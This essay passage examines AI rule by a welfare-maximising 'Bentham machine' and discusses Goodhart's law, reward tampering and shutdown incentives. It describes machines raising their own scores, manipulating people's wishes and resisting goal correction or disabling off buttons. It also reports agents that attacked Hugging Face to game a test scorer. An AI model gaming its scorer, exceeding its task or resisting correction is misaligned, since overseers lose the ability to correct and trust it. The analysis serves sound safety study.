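Someone who values self-government will at least want to know why the machine decides as it does. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that utilitarians might have a reason not to tell her. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an act can be right if nobody finds out and wrong if it becomes known. Suppose a doctor comforts a dying man with a lie. The lie may do good, but if everyone knew that doctors lied to the dying, no dying man would believe his doctor. On this reasoning, the doctor should lie and keep it secret. Sidgwick concluded that the reasoning should be kept secret too, writing that the doctrine "that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

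He disliked this conclusion and thought such puzzles would disappear in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians. Until then, in his view, a utilitarian should teach most people simple rules and keep the exceptions secret.

This is the "Government House utilitarianism" that Sen and Williams described, named after the residence of a colonial governor. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams objected that it splits society into one class that understands the real reasons for the rules and another that just follows the rules. He thought a society should want ethical institutions that don't depend on its members misunderstanding them. The governed can't accept or dispute reasons that the governor hides from them, even if he is kind and his rules are good for them.

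Goodin adopted Williams's label, "Government House utilitarianism", and tried to make it respectable. He argued that utilitarianism belongs in government because governments act through general rules, which people have to know to follow them. This answers Williams's objection for laws and taxes, but not for government decisions that the public doesn't see, and an AI could make many of those.

Publishing the machine's reasons sometimes does no harm, as with the hospital, but in other cases publishing them too soon would spoil the result. Suppose a sound bank is briefly short of cash. If the machine announces this, depositors will rush to withdraw their money and the bank will fail. The machine could instead announce in advance that it withholds its reports on banks for two years. People would not know which bank was in trouble, but they would know what kind of information the machine withheld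 and why, and could object to the policy. Sidgwick's utilitarian could not announce such a policy, because he also conceals that he is withholding anything.

An AI that had to publish at least its rules for what it keeps secret would retain most of the gains from ordinary policy. It would lose the gains that depend on people never learning of a practice, such as killing patients for their organs. A strict utilitarian must count that against the requirement, but the public would have little reason to believe the loss was large, because nobody outside the AI could check whether its secret decisions had done as much good as reported.

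### One planner for the world

A world ruler would need obedience from people who have never shared a government. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a single powerful AI that infers everyone's preferences, estimates a social welfare function from them and maximises it. They call this AI the ideal utilitarian central planner and give three practical arguments against it.

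The first argument is that the calculation is intractable. It adds to Mises's and Hayek's objections the claim that planning under uncertainty is in some cases undecidable, so no computer could solve every such problem, however long it ran. The second is that even if a planner could manage the calculation, it would waste effort, because for some problems a decentralised arrangement such as a market needs exponentially less computation than a central plan. Neither argument rules out a machine that plans very little, as a sensible Bentham machine would.

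Their third argument is political, and it is harder to avoid. Every developer with a realistic chance of building such a system needs investors and is subject to some country's laws. An AI that served humanity impartially would give Americans about 4% of the weight in its decisions, since they are about 4% of the world's people. The US government would be very unlikely to let an American company deploy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that trying to build an impartial planner would more likely lead to a "tyranny of creator values", with terrible results for anyone who lives differently from the creators.

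This does not show that an impartial planner would lack a right to rule, since people often have rights that nobody will respect. It also does not show that humans will stay in charge. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay giving Dean Ball's own views and not the company's, describes how competition might take control away from people without anyone choosing a planner. If a company run entirely by AI does better than one whose human managers slow it down, owners everywhere have a reason to hand control to AI. The political obstacle to an impartial planner does not apply to machines that serve their owners.

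Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems instead of one planner, with each system following norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. The people affected would negotiate these norms, which need not follow the majority. If most users said they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences would favour allowing it, but a negotiated norm might give the copyright owners a veto. A norm for judging what is harmful might also give extra weight to the people most exposed to the harm.

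They claim that this approach doesn't require altruism, because self-interested companies and governments can accept norms that benefit all of them. They also claim that a system that has to obey a limited set of rules needs far less computing power than one that must infer everyone's preferences, and that ordinary people can discuss a rule more easily than a formula for total welfare.

Negotiation can still miss a policy that a Bentham machine would find. Suppose two countries share a river:

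| | Upstream country | Downstream country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Treaty A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Treaty B | 62 | 25 | 87 |

The machine would impose treaty A, but negotiators would reach treaty B because the upstream country does better with no treaty than with A. If the downstream country could give up 13 units to compensate its neighbour, treaty A would leave them with 63 and 37, and both would prefer it to B. So agreement can sometimes recover the larger total, but it rewards the upstream country for its location. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would require a fair starting position or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Animals and future generations can't negotiate, whereas a Bentham machine would at least count their welfare.

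They also ask what happens if people fail to agree. Each group can use its own AI system if the system hardly affects outsiders. Where a system could do serious damage, they hope everyone will accept at least minimal safety standards, because the alternative is conflict. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, which saves the time and effort of actually negotiating.

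Anyone who makes that last suggestion concedes a lot. Harsanyi's imagined choosers wanted the highest average utility and Rawls's wanted maximin, so someone would have to decide which imaginary agreement to use. If an AI worked out the answer and enforced it, Estlund could ask what made it boss. The stronger reply is that people who cannot agree on a few rules are even less likely to agree on how much each person's welfare weighs against everyone else's, which a world planner would need to settle first.

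### Drafting agreements

AI can also help people reach an actual agreement. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of such a system in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free discussion. It works with small groups of about five people:

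1. Each person writes down an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The group criticises the winning draft, and the machine uses the criticisms to write a new one.

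More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements incorporated minority criticisms while still reflecting what most of the group thought.

These effects are modest, but unlike a Bentham machine, the design never estimates how much anyone would gain from a policy, and it leaves the decision to others. Like any vote, though, its rankings leave out how much each person has at stake. Someone who would be badly hurt by the winning draft's recommendations has to make her case in the criticism and hope that the model and the others respond to it.

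Critics have since complained that the system leaves out the part of deliberation Habermas cared about most. Participants write only to a machine, so they cannot persuade or question each other. Agreement may also come from vague wording. A statement that "the county should improve emergency care for all its residents" would please both the town and the valley but leave the site undecided. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that their system does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Whoever trains the model can also influence which opinions its drafts emphasise.

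The last problem is smaller in a mediator than in a ruler, because the participants see the draft and can reject it. The county might do better to use both machines. A Bentham machine could calculate that the valley site is expected to do more good, and a mediator could help residents draft terms that the town would accept, such as new wards for its old hospital. If the town still refused, the council would have to decide, and the residents could vote the councillors out.

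## What could go wrong with a powerful and well-meant maximiser

The sixth premise is that a machine built only to promote welfare would keep to that purpose. Suppose its builders are honest and competent, and the goal they give it is nearly right. The machine scores each policy by estimating the welfare it would produce, and its errors average out to zero. A human official with a nearly right goal usually does nearly the right thing, but a maximiser may not, because it searches for the policy with the highest score, which may be one whose welfare it has overestimated. If it replaced humanity with digital minds that really had more welfare, it would be applying the theory correctly, not failing in this way.

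### A small error and a long search

When a government judges hospitals by their waiting lists, managers can shorten the lists by treating more patients or by making it harder to get on a list. This illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

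The law applies even if nobody cheats. Suppose each policy's score is its true welfare plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the machine picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies, that score will be on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Welfare and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score, and the policy's true welfare is only about 2.3.

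This is disappointing but not dangerous, because the chosen policy is still much better than an average one, and searching through more policies helps. With a million policies, the winner's score is about 6.9 and its true value is about 3.4.

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are practically impossible. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is about 1 in x³, so that one policy in 1,000 has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Most errors are about as small as before, but the top-scoring of 1,000 policies now typically scores around 10, of which only about 0.4 is true welfare. If the machine searches a million policies, the winner scores around 100, of which only about 0.04 is true welfare. True welfare still follows a bell curve, so a score that high almost always comes from error.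 The machine therefore chooses the policy it overestimates most, which is hardly better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is a general pattern. They consider how the average true value of all policies scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, this average falls back to the average for all policies. If the error has a light tail, as a bell curve does, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

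Both results assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. The policies that raise measured welfare most may be harmful, such as handing out a drug that leaves parents cheerful but unable to look after their children. The policy that scores highest could then be much worse than one chosen at random.

A Bentham machine can make very large errors even if it rates each life from 0 to 10, because the total also depends on how many lives it counts. The scale prevents it from overrating any one life by more than 10 points. But if it mistakes a simple program for a mind with a welfare of 1, it can run a trillion copies and overestimate total welfare by a trillion points.

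### How a good aim can fail

AI researchers call it "reward tampering" when a machine raises the reading instead of the thing it measures. Suppose average life satisfaction in the valley is 6, and a hospital would raise it to 6.5. Changing the software that adds up the answers would raise the reading to 9 at almost no cost. A machine will do this only if its goal is a high reading and it has access to the instruments. If its goal is welfare as represented in its world model, it has no reason to tamper, because it would predict that people would be no happier. But builders who train a machine by rewarding high readings cannot easily tell which goal it has learned, because both goals lead to the same behaviour until the machine has a chance to tamper.

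A machine can also raise satisfaction by changing what people want. Suppose a resident's rating of her life is ten times what she has divided by what she wants. She has 60 and wants 100, so her rating is 6. A hospital would raise what she has to 70 and her rating to 7. A campaign that persuaded her to want only 75 would raise her rating to 8, and might cost far less. If welfare is satisfied preferences, the higher rating correctly measures her welfare. This failure can occur only if the machine can influence people's wishes and counts the wishes they end up with. Counting only their present wishes would prevent it, but the machine would then assign little value to schooling for someone who has never wanted any. If welfare is pleasure, the cheapest way to raise it may be to put everyone in Nozick's experience machine.

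Suppose the builders discover that their machine undervalues sleep, and decide to correct its goal. By its present goal, the future is worth 100 units if they leave the goal alone and 95 if they correct it, because the corrected machine would spend money on making nights quieter, which the present goal counts as nearly worthless. Preventing the correction is therefore worth up to 5 units by that goal. The goal its builders gave it is enough to create this incentive, without a survival instinct or a private interest. Asimov's Machines protected themselves for humanity's sake in much the same way. The argument assumes that the machine can foresee the correction, cares what happens afterwards and has some means of interfering, none of which is true of a program that only scores the hospital sites on a list.

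The machine may also give up a large, certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one, a tendency philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose policy A would certainly produce a billion units of welfare. Policy B has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing 10 billion trillion units, perhaps by founding an immense civilisation of digital minds, and otherwise produces nothing. B's expected total is 10 billion units, ten times A's, so the machine chooses B and almost certainly produces nothing.

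This failure requires a goal with no upper limit and a machine that weights every outcome by its probability, however small. Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, argue that the machine would be right. Suppose we would always accept a 1% smaller chance of winning in return for a prize ten times as large. Each exchange looks reasonable, but about 2,750 of them turn a certain prize into a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly larger one. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which exchange was a mistake.

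Even if that argument is sound, nobody can check a probability of one in a trillion. If B's true chance of success is one in a quadrillion, A is a hundred times better. A machine that compares millions of long shots will tend to pick one whose chances it has overrated, for the same reason that it picks overrated policies. The builders could have it ignore any welfare above a trillion units, which would reduce B's expected total to 1. But once the world had reached that limit, the machine would be indifferent to further gains, and to losses that left the total above the limit.

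### What the choices of language models imply

Present AI systems are not Bentham machines, but researchers have tried to infer their values from their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose "A" or "B" between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and then found the utilities that best explained the answers. When a model picked one outcome over another nearly every time, they inferred a large difference in utility.

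The larger models' choices were fairly consistent. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1% of the time, and their utilities for gambles were close to the expected utilities of the possible results. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, whereas a maximiser would always name it.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

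U = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b are numbers that fit the model's choices. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there has the same utility as ten in the second, since ln(10) is 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

A machine that counted everyone equally would value lives the same in every country, and ten times as many lives would count ten times as much. The model's choices depart from this utilitarian sum in both respects. Its curves differ between countries, and they are logarithmic, so going from 1 life to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100. The logarithm may partly come from the method, which infers the size of a difference in value from how reliably the model chooses one option over another.

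The unequal weights may also come from the method. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries using two scales. GPT-4o again showed a hierarchy on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country, but it answered "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing general values such as privacy and truthfulness, and the models did so in between 48.2% and 100% of comparisons.

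The weights also vary with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that several rankings fit a model's choices better than one does.

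These criticisms make it doubtful that GPT-4o has a settled view that a Japanese life is worth ten American ones. They are less reassuring about a model that governs, because it would have to choose between two patients when it had only one dose of vaccine. If a slight bias decided every case where it had no real preference, patients from the same country could lose every time. And if the relative value it put on their lives depended on whether it was drafting a speech or a budget, it would have no single welfare function for anyone to approve.

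AI models are not consistent utilitarians in tests of moral judgement either. In 2024 Giovanni Marraffini and colleagues gave fifteen models questions from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes. Most of the models favoured impartial concern for everyone's welfare but rejected harming one person to help others. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, whereas a utilitarian would judge both only by their results. In another 2025 study, Anita Keshmirian and colleagues found that six models were more accepting of harming one person to benefit others after discussing the case in pairs or threes than when they answered alone. A government made of many AI agents might therefore be more willing to sacrifice people than tests of single agents suggest.

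Mazeika and colleagues studied resistance to correction by asking models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of stronger preferences. The researchers note that this is not evidence that present models actively resist changes to their values. A model may also rate a change poorly when asked without acting to prevent it.

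The clearest recent case of a system pursuing a score comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a computer security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR cautions that it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that are often unreliable. The test also had nothing to do with welfare, so the case is only indirect evidence about an AI that maximises welfare. But it makes reward tampering,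 in which a system interferes with how it is scored, harder to dismiss as a purely theoretical concern.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences without being certain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. An attempt to switch the machine off would then be evidence that it was about to do something people didn't want.

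Suppose the machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it lets a human decide, and she always stops bad plans and allows good ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the machine has a reason to leave her able to switch it off.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still better than acting at once. In this example the machine defers whenever her chance of error is below its own estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. That is sensible as long as the estimate is accurate. But as the machine learns more, it may become 99% sure of its plan. It will then defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time, so it will ignore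 almost everyone, even if it is mistaken.

An AI that ruled the world would also have to decide whose attempts to stop it count as evidence that it is making a mistake. If a minister tries to stop a tax that would hurt his friends, his attempt is evidence of his own interests but not much evidence of the public's. Bentham would have wanted the AI to ignore him. However, an AI that can dismiss one person's objection as self-interested could also dismiss a majority's.

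### Searching less hard

Another remedy is to stop the machine from always choosing the top-scoring option. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed "quantilizers", which pick at random from, say, the best-scoring 10% of the policies that people might ordinarily adopt. If one in 10,000 ordinary policies is a disaster that the score doesn't reflect, at most one in 1,000 of the top 10% will be such disasters. A maximiser has no such protection, because it would choose the disaster if that had the highest score.

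When the score is fairly reliable, choosing at random from the top 10% of policies gives a worse result than choosing the highest-scoring one. In the example with bell curves, the random choice has a true welfare of about 1.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies. The protection also weakens as choices are repeated. A government that makes 1,000 such choices, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. And if the policies that people ordinarily adopt are often bad, picking from among them is not very safe.

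Developers of language models often use a different restraint: they train a system to score highly but penalise it for departing from the original system's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may achieve nothing when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose a machine behaves normally except in one decision out of 10,000, when it takes an action whose benefit the score overstates by a million units. Its average score rises by 100 while its behaviour hardly changes, so the penalty can be tiny.

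They also examined two open-source systems that score the answers of language models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for texts that one of the systems would score extremely highly. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and incurred a large penalty. So the restraint may work for such systems, but we can't infer from this what kind of errors a measure of national welfare would have. Limiting the score of each outcome would prevent the extreme case, but limiting only the average score would not, because the machine could reach that limit through a few wildly overrated actions and have no reason to do anything else well.

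### Votes, filters and power

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Suppose 40 delegates are total utilitarians, 35 defend rights and 25 follow maximin. If a ban on a minority religion would raise total welfare, the utilitarians vote for it, but the others defeat it by 60 to 40. Delegates can also trade votes, giving way on one issue to gain support on another that matters more under their theory.

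This would block many of the most alarming policies, including most long shots. But someone has to decide how many seats each theory gets, and whether two versions of utilitarianism count as one party or two. With three or more options, majority voting can also produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Running a machine this way also means giving up the fourth premise, that only total welfare matters. Goodhart's law still applies, because if every delegate relies on the same faulty readings, they may all vote for the same overrated policy.

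Berdoz and Wattenhofer would let any system propose actions, but a filter would check each one before it is taken. The filter allows an action only if some policy could still be expected to achieve a minimum level of total welfare afterwards. It includes a safety margin for errors in the world model, and if no action passes, the system stops. This approach has weaker requirements for the world model than their main theorem does.

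The margin can be very large. Suppose the minimum is 5 and the other figures are the same as for the main theorem, which give a highest possible total of 20. If the world model gives the bridge in the county's example a 26% chance when the true chance is 25%, and this is the model's worst error, the formula gives a margin of about 9.2. An action then needs an estimated total of at least 14.9 to pass. If the model gives a 30% chance instead, the margin is about 44, more than the highest possible total, so the filter blocks every action. These figures ignore sampling errors, which would raise the margin further.

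A filter that forbids everything prevents harmful actions, but it would also endanger people by stopping the government from responding to an epidemic. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that a poor world model would make their safe policy useless. The filter also measures danger by people's ratings of possible futures, so it would not stop an action that ruined their lives if the predicted ratings stayed high.

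*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a machine that would promote people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, instead of their welfare. The machine would not guess which goals those are. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability that a person could achieve it if she tried, squares the probability, and adds up the results. Her power is the logarithm of that sum to base 2. If she can certainly achieve any one of four goals, the sum is 4 and she has 2 bits of power. If she has an even chance of achieving each, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and she has 0 bits. The maximisation is "soft" because the machine usually picks actions with high scores but does not always pick the highest.

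This avoids the incentive to make people easier to satisfy, since persuading someone to want less does not give her more options. It also avoids the utility monster, because nobody can have more than a 100% chance of achieving a goal. The formula for combining people's power favours those with little. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers the total by ½, and no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it. But giving that other person a second such choice, so that she has 2 bits of power instead of 1, adds ¼, so three such gains outweigh one person's loss of her last choice. The objection about sacrificing individuals therefore applies to maximising power as well as welfare.

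Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way without being told where the human wanted to go. The task was very simple, and their theoretical analysis of harder cases is less reassuring. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might acquire more power than they have, for instance through research that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help, and it might also disable a pause button if it calculated that its help was very valuable. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But a machine that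 measured power wrongly would also disable the button that destroys it, for the same reason.

### Mistakes that nobody can vote out

Human governments also pursue bad measures and resist correction, but a ruler that nobody can remove can keep a mistaken policy in place for much longer. Researchers call this lock-in. Suppose a policy lowers a country's welfare by 5% for as long as it lasts. If voters replace the government after eight years, the country has lost 40% of one year's welfare. If a ruler that nobody can remove keeps the policy for a thousand years, the country loses fifty years' worth.

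A world ruler's mistakes would also be harder to notice, because there would be no other government to compare it with. If it ran the surveys, its own results might be the only evidence that anything was wrong. Some mistakes look like common sense at the time. If someone had built Edgeworth's machine in 1881 and given it permanent power, it might still be allocating income by his estimates of how much pleasure women and labourers can feel. A machine that revised its estimates with new evidence could correct some of these errors, but it could not correct a mistaken idea of what counts as evidence.

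Supporters of machine rule can reply that human rule also risks permanent disaster. A nuclear war could end civilisation, and a dictator with an army of obedient machines might never lose power. These risks are one reason some people favour a handover. Suppose human rule has a 0.1% chance each year of ending in a permanent catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is then about 63%. If a machine would remove this danger but has a 30% chance of locking in an equally bad mistake, people would be safer under the machine.

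Nobody knows either figure, but the reply is right that keeping humans in charge is not automatically the cautious choice. That doesn't mean people should hand over power now. On the same figures, waiting ten years adds only about 1% to the risk of catastrophe. Waiting would be much better if research in those years could reduce the machine's chance of a permanent mistake from 30% to 20%, but it would only add to the danger if nobody did the research.
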